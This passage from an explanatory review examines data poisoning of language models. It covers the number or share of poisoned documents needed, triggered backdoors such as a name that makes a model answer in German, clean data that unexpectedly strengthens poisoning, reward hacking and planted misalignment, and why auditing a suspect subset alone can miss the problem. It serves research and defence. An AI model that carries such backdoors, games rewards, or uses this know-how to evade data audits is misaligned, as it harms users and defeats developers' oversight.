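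*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study of broad shifts in sentiment, also found that its attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) also offers some theoretical support. It analyses a very simple classifier whose training data contains a trigger. If the classifier can only use features fixed in advance, then when the corrupted share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to have the same effect. If the classifier can learn new features, it develops a separate detector for the trigger, which then need only be about three times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes.

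That detector illustrates an added instruction well, but the theory does not explain why the number of corrupted documents needed stays constant. Its formulas contain only the corrupted share of the data, so if the trigger's strength is fixed, enough clean data would still defeat the attack.

### Slow fading and the limits of the count

Training on clean text weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over thousands of steps. In one run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each drop took longer than the last. How fast a backdoor faded also depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they compared too few mixtures to find a rule. In the Llama experiment, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

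Examples that opposed the planted behaviour worked much faster. When the team fine-tuned the backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, about 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, although far more ordinary English examples had made little difference. The corrective examples did not need to contain the trigger as long as they discouraged German answers, which suggests that clean data can compensate when it bears on the response.

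A toy calculation shows how forgetting could decide between a threshold in the count and one in the share. Suppose that each poisoned document adds one unit of strength to the planted rule, and that the clean text before the next one removes a fraction *f* of the strength so far. After *k* poisoned documents, the strength is

*A* = (1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*) / *f*.

If *f* is practically zero, *A* equals *k*, and only the number of poisoned documents matters. If *f* is 1 per cent, *A* can never exceed 100, however many poisoned documents there are, so a backdoor that needs 150 units would never appear. Doubling the clean text between the poisoned documents would roughly double *f* and halve this ceiling to about 50. The outcome would therefore depend on the poisoned documents' share of the training data.

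On this account, a triggered behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents because little ordinary text works against it. Ordinary text constantly works against a broad change of sentiment, so that change depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The account also implies that the number of documents needed cannot stay constant at some very low share. When the largest model was trained with 250 poisoned documents, about a billion tokens of clean text separated each from the next. If every document had the same effect, and the behaviour appears only when the accumulated effect exceeds that of 100 documents, then over each gap the model must have lost less than 1 per cent of what it had learned of the rule.

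That is surprisingly little, given that the Pythia backdoor visibly weakened over several billion tokens. Perhaps a rule fades more slowly when the model learns it from widely spaced examples, or perhaps the largest model learned more from each document than the smaller ones did. The toy calculation also can't explain cases where clean data strengthens a backdoor, as *Homeopathic Learning* reports.

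### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

One theoretical argument seems to imply that more clean data should always help. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, considered a classifier that has to give the right label to one particular input. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean training examples from which any learning method could do this reliably. The conjecture is that with a training set of size *N*, even the best defence can tolerate only on the order of

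*N*/*n*

poisoned examples. The tolerable number grows in proportion to the data set, while the tolerable share stays at about 1/*n*. A task that takes more examples to learn is easier to poison.

If a dataset of *N* examples contains *N*/*n* poisoned ones, a random sample of *n* examples will contain one on average, so a learner that needs *n* examples can no longer rely on getting a clean sample. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker, who knows what the clean data looks like and can remove examples as well as add them. It has been proved for three simplified classification problems, including one where the examples of each class form a round cloud of points, but not for the general case.

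A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each and picks the label with the most votes. Suppose it divides CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, into 100 groups of 500, and for one test image 80 models vote "cat", 10 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other labels. An added image goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote. After 34 changes from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins by 46 to 44, but after 36 it loses. The defence therefore tolerates 34 poisoned images, or 0.07 per cent of the data. With ten times as many images in groups of the same size, and the same proportions of votes, it would tolerate about 350.

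The conjecture covers targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a wrong answer on a known input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) discusses how the conjecture might extend to attacks on a model's general accuracy. Averaging the tolerable dose over all test inputs would treat each input as if it had its own poisoned examples, but a single poisoned set affects them all. A backdoor differs from both kinds of attack because it has to work on any prompt that contains the trigger.

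Even apart from that, the conjecture is compatible with a constant count, because it limits what the best possible defence can achieve, whereas Souly and colleagues studied ordinary training without a defence. Ordinary training may fail at 250 poisoned documents however large the data set is, while a better method could tolerate more of them as the data grows.

Dividing the data might help because the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. If a developer split a corpus with 250 poisoned documents at random into ten parts and trained a model on each, every model would get about 25 of them, well below the number at which the gibberish backdoor appears. This inference is untested, and the method would have serious drawbacks. Each model would learn from only a tenth of the text, and free-form answers are harder to put to a vote than labels.

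Voting also restores the compensation that a single model seems to lack. In the CIFAR-10 example, clean groups can outvote corrupted ones, much as normal mtDNA makes up for mutant copies. The vote fails only when the attacker has corrupted more than a third of the groups, so the threshold is again in the tens of per cent, but it is now a share of models rather than training examples.

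## When adding clean data strengthens the corruption

Extra normal copies of mtDNA help a cell through complementation or, at worst, do nothing, but extra clean training data can make a model worse. In November 2026, *Homeopathic Learning* reported that some poisoned examples did nothing by themselves but planted a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind. The name refers to homeopathy, a pseudoscience which holds that dilution makes a remedy stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, stress that they worked with small models and constructed data sets. Even so, the finding contradicts the prediction that more clean data never makes a model worse.

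### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The team told Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German. This "teacher" then continued lists of numbers for users who gave their name as Michael. The team kept only plain lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. For the clean examples, the same model continued similar lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

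The team fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, the "students", on these lists and then asked them ordinary questions, such as what their favourite colour was. A student trained on only 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, cutting the poisoned share from 100 per cent to less than 5, students answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

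The larger data set also meant more training steps, but the extra steps do not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4 per cent. In a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, adding clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones raised the figure from 0 to 98.7 per cent.

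The team also varied the share of poisoned lists in a training set fixed at 30,000 lists. The rate of German answers was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero again when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked at 46 per cent when 35 per cent of the lists were poisoned, so the peak's height and position are uncertain. But the same rise and fall appeared in those runs, and with teachers that answered in Spanish or French.

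The mitochondrial model does not allow for such a peak. A single threshold also cannot describe this curve, because the rate crosses any given level once as it rises and again as it falls. Someone who compared only an entirely clean training set with an entirely poisoned one would conclude that the poison was harmless.

### Birds, reward hacking and digits

Subliminal learning generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so the result might have been specific to that method. To check, the team ran three experiments without a teacher.

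The first experiment used bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Earlier work had shown that training on names no longer in use can make a model answer as if it were the 19th century. After training on 600 such names, all given to a user named Michael, Qwen3-8B answered this way in 8.1 per cent of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received names still in use raised the rate to 71.9 per cent. Both rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When a rater checked 220 answers that the judge had flagged in related Gemma runs, only 55.5 per cent showed a coherent 19th-century persona. The increase would still be large if the true rates were half as high.

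The second experiment tested reward hacking, which means exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing the task properly. In one example, the score for a definition depended on its proportion of technical terms, and the answer was just a list of such terms. The team paired these examples with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model will not adopt it elsewhere. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

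After training only on reward hacking, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of general questions under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When 20 per cent of the examples were reward hacking and the rest clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent. Every training set had 970 examples, so 194 bad examples mixed with clean ones led to more misaligned answers than 970 bad ones alone. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near that of the untrained model. The team reported each run at its worst point in training, which inflates the rates a little in both conditions.

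The third experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, and the team tested whether a patch would make the network call these digits 7 too. With 500 poisoned digits, it did so 9.8 per cent of the time. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 per cent, although the network then saw each poisoned digit only about 8 times during training instead of 38. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent.

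The results for the digits 0 to 4 suggest the cause. The network trained only on poisoned examples classified 83.5 per cent of these digits as 7 even without the patch, because it had linked the wrong label to the digits themselves. The clean examples broke that link and left the patch as the only sign of a 7.

Misalignment rose much more in a further experiment than in the reward-hacking one. The experiment used number lists again, this time from a teacher trained to be misaligned only towards Michael. Students trained on 300,000 of the lists it wrote for Michael gave him misaligned answers 13.5 per cent of the time. Mixing those lists with clean ones, which the teacher wrote for other users, raised the rate to as much as 74.6 per cent. When the original model wrote the clean lists instead, the rate was 33.6 per cent.

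### How the credit moves from the task to the trigger

Every poisoned list includes both a number-continuation task and the name Michael, so the data doesn't show which of the two is linked to German. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a similar ambiguity in a set of helpful French answers written entirely in capitals. A model trained on them might learn to write French, to write in capitals, or both.

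*Homeopathic Learning* proposes that training links the trait mostly to the task, because the task is a much stronger feature of the example than one name. An ordinary question contains no number list, so the student answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the name becomes the better explanation for the trait.

The team expressed this idea as a ridge regression, a statistical method that divides an effect among several causes while penalising large changes. The penalty works like a number of imaginary examples without the trait, *a* of them containing only the task and *c* containing only the trigger. Since the task is the stronger feature, *a* is much smaller than *c*. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*_c clean examples, the fraction of the trait credited to the trigger is

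*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)).

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt without the trigger. For illustration, the team set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the last two terms are 0.3 and 30, so *L* is 1/31.3, or about 3 per cent. With 100,000 clean examples and *q* = 1, the last term falls to 0.015 and *L* rises to 76 per cent. The model also gives the credit that goes to the task.

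| Clean examples added | Credited to the task | Credited to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

Each row adds up to less than 100 per cent because the penalty stops the student from learning the whole trait. Adding clean examples lowers the total the student learns, from 99 to 77 per cent in this illustration, but moves most of what remains to the trigger. Only the share in the last column affects answers to ordinary questions.

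For a training set of fixed size, *L* is highest when the corrupted share is about

√*q* / (1 + √*q*),

which is never more than half. In the German experiment the clean and poisoned prompts were very similar, so *q* should be close to 1 and the peak close to 50 per cent. The observed peaks at 30 and 35 per cent imply a *q* of only about 0.2 to 0.3. Either the lists differed more for the model than they appear to, or the formula leaves out something important. It also wrongly implies that more examples of both kinds always strengthen the effect. In the experiment with the misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a rate of 70 per cent, while 150,000 of each gave 26 per cent.

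Measurements of internal activity in two students support the general idea. The team compared the change in each student's activity with the change a German instruction causes in the original model. In the student trained on the mixture, the name Michael shifted activity in the German direction about 80 per cent as far as the instruction did, while other names hardly shifted it in that direction. In the student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the shift was about 14 per cent for Michael and 7 per cent for other names, too little to produce any German answers.

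Dubiński and colleagues tested training mixtures with different shares of insecure code. On some questions, such as one that offered to grant the model a wish, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share. A similar shift of credit may be part of the reason, as the code format acted much like a trigger. But insecure code alone was enough to make their models misaligned, so the regression does not fit this case well.

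### A minimum number of poisoned examples

Clean data cannot create a backdoor from almost nothing. The team kept 100,000 clean lists and varied the number of poisoned ones.

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

This curve looks like a threshold, with a silent range, a steep rise and a plateau. The regression correctly implies that when there are few poisoned examples, the effect is limited however much clean data there is. But with the illustrative constants, *L* rises only from 0.21 to 0.25 between 400 and 500 examples. A sharp step would require another mechanism. Perhaps the student switches to German only once the trigger's influence is strong enough.

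The limit is also less sharp than it appears in the table. In five other runs with 500 poisoned lists, 100,000 clean ones and the same batch size, three students never answered in German. The other two peaked at 6 and 30 per cent.

The minimum seems to depend on how many poisoned examples fall in each mini-batch. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, a batch of 128 contains 0.64 poisoned lists on average. Batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced no German, although training with smaller batches took more steps. With batches of 256, which contain 1.27 poisoned lists on average, the three students reached 24, 2 and 24 per cent German.

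Too much clean data can therefore weaken the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, two students reached 10 and 24 per cent with 25,000 added clean lists, but only 0 and 2 per cent with 200,000. However, the backdoor does not strictly require one poisoned example per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, students still reached 42 to 62 per cent when batches averaged only 0.48 poisoned examples.

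Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, and in their pretraining runs these examples were far too rare for every batch to contain one. Their poisoned documents openly showed the behaviour they taught, whereas a number list carries only a faint trace of German. This may be why the composition of each batch matters more here.

### When clean data does not have this effect

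The contrast between clean and poisoned examples depends on a trigger. When the team removed the names from all the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90 per cent.

The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the students answered only in English. Replacing half the lists only weakened the effect, lowering the rate from 33.6 per cent to 28.4 or 10.4 per cent, depending on who had written the answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, a general instruction set called Alpaca raised misalignment slightly, from 6.7 per cent with poison alone to 9.7 per cent. The poisoned tasks were also short everyday requests, so Alpaca was probably at least loosely related to them.

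Some poisoned data can work without clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it never answered in German after training on 15,000 poisoned lists alone, but it did so on average 26 per cent of the time with 50,000, 76 per cent with 100,000 and 100 per cent with 200,000. The regression does not fit this result, because without clean data it limits *L* to about 3 per cent at any number of poisoned examples. How the researchers make the poison also matters. When they added the name Michael only after the teacher had written the lists, training on 30,000 poisoned lists alone made Qwen3-8B answer Michael in German 28 to 70 per cent of the time.

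In ordinary subliminal learning, which uses no trigger, the poisoned data often has a strong effect by itself. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a student model that named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1 per cent of answers after training only on a biased teacher's number sequences, compared with 3.1 per cent for the original model. Clean data can then weaken the effect, as one would expect. *Homeopathic Learning* cites an earlier experiment in which drawing a quarter of the training data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the transfer.

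Risky financial advice is another case where the bad data causes misalignment without any clean data. After training on 1,500 such examples with no trigger, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 19 to 25 per cent of the time, and adding 30,000 ordinary instruction examples brought the rate back to about its original level. When the bad examples carried an inoculation prompt, the model trained with the same clean data gave misaligned answers about half the time under that prompt and behaved normally without it. The clean data confined the misalignment here, as it did in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, but did not cause it.

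The effect also depends on the training method. Gemma never learned to answer in German when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, an optimiser that scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. The team did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, so it is unclear whether the effect would occur by accident in a large developer's data.

### Testing a suspect subset by itself

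Suppose a developer buys 5,000 number lists from an outside supplier and fine-tunes a small model on them to see whether they are safe. If the lists behaved like those in the German experiment, the result would be 0 per cent. The developer might then add them to 100,000 similar lists from its own model and create the backdoor. This audit tests the subset alone, but whether the subset is harmful can depend on the rest of the training set.

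Reading the examples one at a time would not help either, because none of the lists contains German. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters* that judging documents individually works well when they plainly show the behaviour, but is much harder when the signal is faint and spread over the whole data set. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls data auditing significantly underdeveloped and says that many filters that work in controlled tests remove too much good data at scale.

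A better test would train one model on the full mixture and another on the same mixture without the suspect subset. *ToxScreen* (2026) trained a similar control for each poisoned model, using only the clean examples. These included the poisoned instructions without the trigger, paired with harmless answers, to keep the bad behaviour tied to the trigger. An attacker could add such examples too, or the developer's own data might already provide the contrast.

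The mixture test is expensive, and a scaled-down version could miss the problem. A twentieth of the German training set would contain 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean lists. The corrupted share would be unchanged, but there would be fewer poisoned lists than the smallest number that worked in the full experiment. The auditor would also have to include the trigger in the test questions. To find candidate triggers, the auditor could look for features that the suspect examples share and the rest of the data lacks, such as a name, a template or a supplier's tag.

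Features that identify a source could also arise without an attacker. A developer may attach an inoculation prompt only to examples of bad behaviour, or train one model on the outputs of several models that each specialise in a different subject. If one of those models had an unwanted trait, its subject could become the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests removing or standardising these features before mixing the data. The team has not tested this as a defence, but it resembles removing the names, which stopped the German backdoor every time. It would be harder to do when the distinguishing feature is the subject itself.

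## Limited model capacity as a cause of real thresholds

A language model can hold only a limited amount of information, and training tends to fill that capacity with whatever reduces the model's errors most. A model may therefore learn almost nothing from a small part of its data, however long it trains, but learn that part quickly if its share of the data is above a critical level. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of such a threshold, found by mixing invented biographies into web text. The critical share falls as models grow, and for a single planted rule it may be too low to offer much protection against the model learning that rule.

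### Invented biographies in web text

Gu and colleagues generated biographies of hundreds of thousands of fictional people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A model can recall these facts only by memorising them, since they cannot be inferred from anything else in the data. The team mixed the biographies with web pages and trained models from scratch on 32 billion tokens. They then prompted each model with the start of a sentence about a named person, such as one about their birth city, and counted only exact answers as correct.

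A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, gave these results, averaged over three runs.

| Biographies' share of training data | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4 per cent, so the model learned nothing measurable at shares up to 20 per cent and almost nothing at 25. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed at the level of guessing up to a share of 30 per cent and reached about 80 per cent accuracy at 40. This step looks sharper, but the team tested this model only at intervals of 10 percentage points. They saw similar steps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained on fewer biographies and much more briefly.

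At a low share, a model is trained on each biography less often, so the flat part of the curve might only reflect too little exposure. To test this, the team trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer at a share of 20 per cent, until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy stayed near zero. The larger model also failed at 20 per cent after processing each biography about 200 times.

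Counting only exact answers can make gradual learning look sudden. But the step also appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure of prediction error that would show partial learning.

Extra training still helps close to the threshold, but the amount needed rises steeply. For shares above 40 per cent, the training that the small model needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly inversely proportional to the share. At 25 per cent, it needed more than 2.9 times as much as a power law fitted to higher shares predicted. The threshold may therefore be where learning becomes impractically slow rather than where it stops, though the difference matters little to a developer with a fixed training budget.

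### Why rare facts lose out to web text

The small model's estimated capacity was large enough to store all the biographies. Specifying one of 33,600 possible birth dates takes about 15 bits of information, and specifying all five facts about a person takes about 46, so the 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, this model could store 140 million bits, and the biographies would use about a tenth of its capacity.

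They explain the threshold by arguing that the biographies compete with web text for the model's capacity. If a model trains only on equally frequent facts, the amount it learns should grow in proportion to its capacity, with no threshold. Web text changes this because it always contains more to learn.

Suppose that a fact comes up with frequency *f*, so *f* = 1/400,000,000 means once in every 400 million tokens. Storing one bit of that fact saves the model one bit of error each time it comes up, or *f* bits per token on average. The same bit of capacity could instead improve the model's predictions of web text. Experiments suggest that the error on web text falls as a power of the model's capacity *M*:

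error = *C* + *A* / *M*^α.

Here *C* is the error that no model can avoid, and *A* and α are constants. The slope of this curve gives the saving from one extra bit, which is α*A* / *M*^(α+1). A model that makes the best use of its capacity therefore learns the fact only if

*f* > α*A* / *M*^(α+1).

Strictly, the right-hand side should also be multiplied by web text's share of the data, but this matters little when that share is close to 1. The biographies are equally frequent, so they all become worth learning at the same point, which explains the step. A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, so using another bit of capacity there reduces the loss by less, and rarer facts become worth storing. The critical frequency falls in proportion to 1/*M*^(α+1).

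If *N* biographies are equally common and together make up a share *r* of the data, the frequency of each is proportional to *r*/*N*. The critical share is then proportional to

*N* / *M*^(α+1).

The formula implies, surprisingly, that at a fixed share, discarding some biographies and repeating the rest more often should help the model learn. The team tested this by training the 410-million-parameter model with a 20 per cent share of biographies and varying how many different ones were included.

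| Different biographies | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The values in the last rows probably decline because the test covered all 1.28 million people, and a model trained on a quarter of them could recall only about a quarter of the facts.

All the results for this model are consistent with a single critical frequency. The model failed when each biography made up 0.25 parts per million of the training data or less, and succeeded at 0.28 parts per million or more, whether the team had changed the biographies' share of the data or their number. A 20 per cent share can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how varied the material is. For corrupted data, this suggests that a model is more likely to learn one false claim repeated many times than the same volume of unrelated errors.

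### How the critical share falls with model size

Gu and colleagues fitted the error on web text for models of various sizes and found α to be about 0.283, so the critical frequency should fall as models grow, with an exponent of 1.283. To measure the exponent directly, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The resulting exponent was 1.152, reasonably close to the predicted value.

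The main experiments suggest a weaker dependence on size. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn the biographies when each made up roughly 0.8 to 0.9 parts per million of its data, about three times the critical frequency for the 410-million-parameter model. An exponent of 1.152 would predict a factor of almost eight, but the exponent that fits these two models is only about 0.6 to 0.75. The difference may arise because the theory assumes that a model has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, and the larger model had far less training for its size.

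For 1.28 million biographies, the critical share for the 410-million-parameter model is about a third of the data. For a model ten times larger trained on the same biographies, an exponent of 1.283 implies a critical share smaller by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19, which is just under 2 per cent. With the measured exponent of 1.152, the share falls to a little over 2 per cent, and with the weaker dependence it falls only to between 6 and 9 per cent.

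Testing a data set on a small model can therefore be misleading. If a tenth of the data were corrupted in this way, the 410-million-parameter model would show no effect, while the model ten times larger might memorise most of the corrupted material. Gu and colleagues similarly warn about using small models to judge useful data.

The law also predicts how many times a fact must appear. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the required number of appearances is proportional to *M* × 1/*M*^(α+1), or 1/*M*^α. With α = 0.283, it falls by a factor of only about 2.4 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A nearly constant count across model sizes, such as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, is therefore not in itself evidence against a capacity limit. Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because they varied the amount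 of clean data with the same model.

### Real facts and forgotten ones

The pattern also holds roughly for real knowledge. Gu and colleagues tested released models on questions from Wikidata, and used the page views of Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for how often each subject appears in training data. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, approximately following a power law. The relationship is too loose to give precise estimates. When the team used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent range from 80 billion to more than 3 trillion.

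In real data, the threshold tends to look like a slope. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics. The references' accuracy followed a smooth S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic, which together explained 60 per cent of the variation. Individual facts may still have thresholds. Because the facts within a topic differ in frequency, their thresholds would average out to a slope, as those of individual fibres do in a weakening muscle.

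The capacity argument describes the best possible use of a model's capacity, but not how training reaches it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this in small networks trained on a mixture of common and rare tasks. Each time a narrow network trained on the rare task, it learned a little of it, but training on the common tasks then erased that progress. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks so well that those tasks caused only weak updates, so progress on the rare task accumulated. The team found a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

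Forgetting of this kind could explain why 3,000 repetitions did not help the 70-million-parameter model. Each biography appeared only about once every 170 million tokens, so training on other text had plenty of time to erase what the model had learned from it. But nobody has measured the traces of individual biographies in that model.

### A limited resource in cells and in models

The threshold in a cell also comes from a limited resource, its spare capacity, but that capacity compensates for damage already present. When rare material is below the critical share of the training data, the model has hardly learned it, so there is little damage to compensate for.

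Extra capacity therefore helps a cell tolerate a higher mutant share, as the formula *h* = 1 − 1/*s* shows, but it can make a model more vulnerable. A model with more capacity learns material that makes up a smaller share of its data, which is a disadvantage if that material is harmful.

In the silent range, an inhibitor such as azide can reveal a cell's shrinking reserve, but a similar stress test should find almost nothing in a model below the critical share, because even its validation loss shows no sign that it has learned the biographies. Wang and colleagues' models with 5 per cent bad data were more like the cell, since the activation of their toxic persona feature rose before their behaviour changed.

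### Why one planted rule may escape the limit

The biographies differ from most corrupted data in two ways. They were harmless and nothing in the web text contradicted them, so the experiment does not show how a model handles a falsehood that competes with a known truth. They were also numerous and unrelated, so learning one did not help the model learn another, whereas the poisoned documents behind a backdoor usually all teach the same rule.

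One can infer from the capacity argument that such a rule could have a very low critical share, though the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that a rule takes 1,000 bits to store and saves 100 bits of error in each poisoned document, and that each document is as long as a biography. Each bit used for the rule then saves 0.1 bits whenever any poisoned document comes up. A bit used for one of 320,000 biographies saves a full bit, but only when that biography comes up. If the poisoned documents and the biographies make up the same total share of the training data, each bit used for the rule therefore saves 320,000 × 0.1, or 32,000, times as much error. If the critical share for the biographies is 30 per cent, the rule's is about 0.001 per cent, even in a model with only 70 million parameters.

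A larger model would have an even lower critical share. An attack is then more likely to be limited by the number of examples the model needs to learn the rule than by the capacity needed to store it.

Two experiments with harmless rules support part of this reasoning. Gu and colleagues added worked examples to a collection of mathematical text, each showing how to find the largest of 30 numbers. The examples made up less than 0.02 per cent of the collection's tokens. When the collection was half of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model solved 60 per cent of new problems, although it had trained on fewer than 3,500 different examples. The task still had a threshold, but the model learned the task when the examples were less than 0.01 per cent of all its training data. A model of the same size needed about 30 per cent for the biographies.

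Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters to name the larger of two countries. The models never learned the task when such comparisons made up 0.01 per cent of the data, but they did at 0.1 per cent. At the lower share, they usually picked whichever country came first or last in the question. The task requires the sizes of only about 200 countries and territories, so its threshold should be far lower than the one for 320,000 biographies. However, the total amount of text was fixed, so the models trained at the lower share saw only a tenth as many comparisons, and too little exposure could explain their failure.

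Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed how rules and unrelated facts compete for a model's limited capacity in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. Their experiments indicate that more complex rules can require larger models. Limited capacity might therefore offer some protection against a complex planted behaviour, but little against a simple one.

### Later tests with false or biased data

No published study appears to have repeated the biography experiment with false or harmful content across many shares of the training data and many model sizes. The closest studies address parts of the argument, and one gives a reason to doubt it.

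Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, as a fraction of the total for that solution and every wrong one the generator could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 per cent, so it mildly favoured the correct solutions. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters scored between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, so they did not favour the correct solutions. They scored slightly below 50 mainly because the false solutions were shorter.

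This fits the idea that models absorb a consistent falsehood more readily than scattered errors. But Krestnikov also tested whether a false rule is easier to reject when it takes more information to store, and found no such effect. In the 86-million-parameter model, the score was 55.6 per cent for a rule with one stored constant and 51.3 per cent for a rule with 64. If anything, the model resisted the simpler rule slightly more. That counts against the inference about rules that take little information to store. However, half the solutions were wrong in every run, and at that share even a rule that takes a lot of information to store may be well past its threshold.

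A capacity limit also seems to matter little when a false answer replaces one the model already knows. The models that Churina and colleagues trained on false facts showed no obvious silent range, perhaps because replacing "Paris" with "Marseille" takes almost no extra capacity. When all the texts were false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after only about 100,000 tokens.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested much lower shares in pretraining. The researchers planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so 52 to 55 per cent of the time. The table gives the increase over this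 baseline, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest models.

| Planted share of tokens | 65 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 18.7 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 19.0 |

The effect grew gradually and then levelled off, with no clear range where it was absent, even at these tiny shares. The smallest increases could be noise, since the test had only 20 pairs of statements for each pair of companies. A preference between two companies takes about as little capacity to store as any information can, so the threshold here should be very low if the capacity argument is right.

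The larger model was more affected at the two lowest shares, which is also consistent with the argument, but it had trained on 20 times as much text and therefore saw 20 times as many planted tokens at each share. The small model shifted by 9.5 points with about 260,000 planted tokens, and the large one shifted by 11.2 points with about 520,000. Most of the difference between the models therefore seems to come from the amount of planted text rather than from their capacity. Further training on clean conversations reduced the large model's shift to about 3 points or less at every share.

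## Gradual loss of quality, and apparent steps that are not thresholds

Corrupted data can harm a model without any threshold. When Halder, Dey and Pehlevan pretrained language models on partly corrupted text, the models' predictions of clean text worsened smoothly as the corrupted share rose. The decline may be just as smooth in some other experiments where it looks abrupt. A pass-or-fail score, a small number of tested shares or a sudden change partway through training can each create the false appearance of a threshold in the corrupted share.

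### A power law for lost quality

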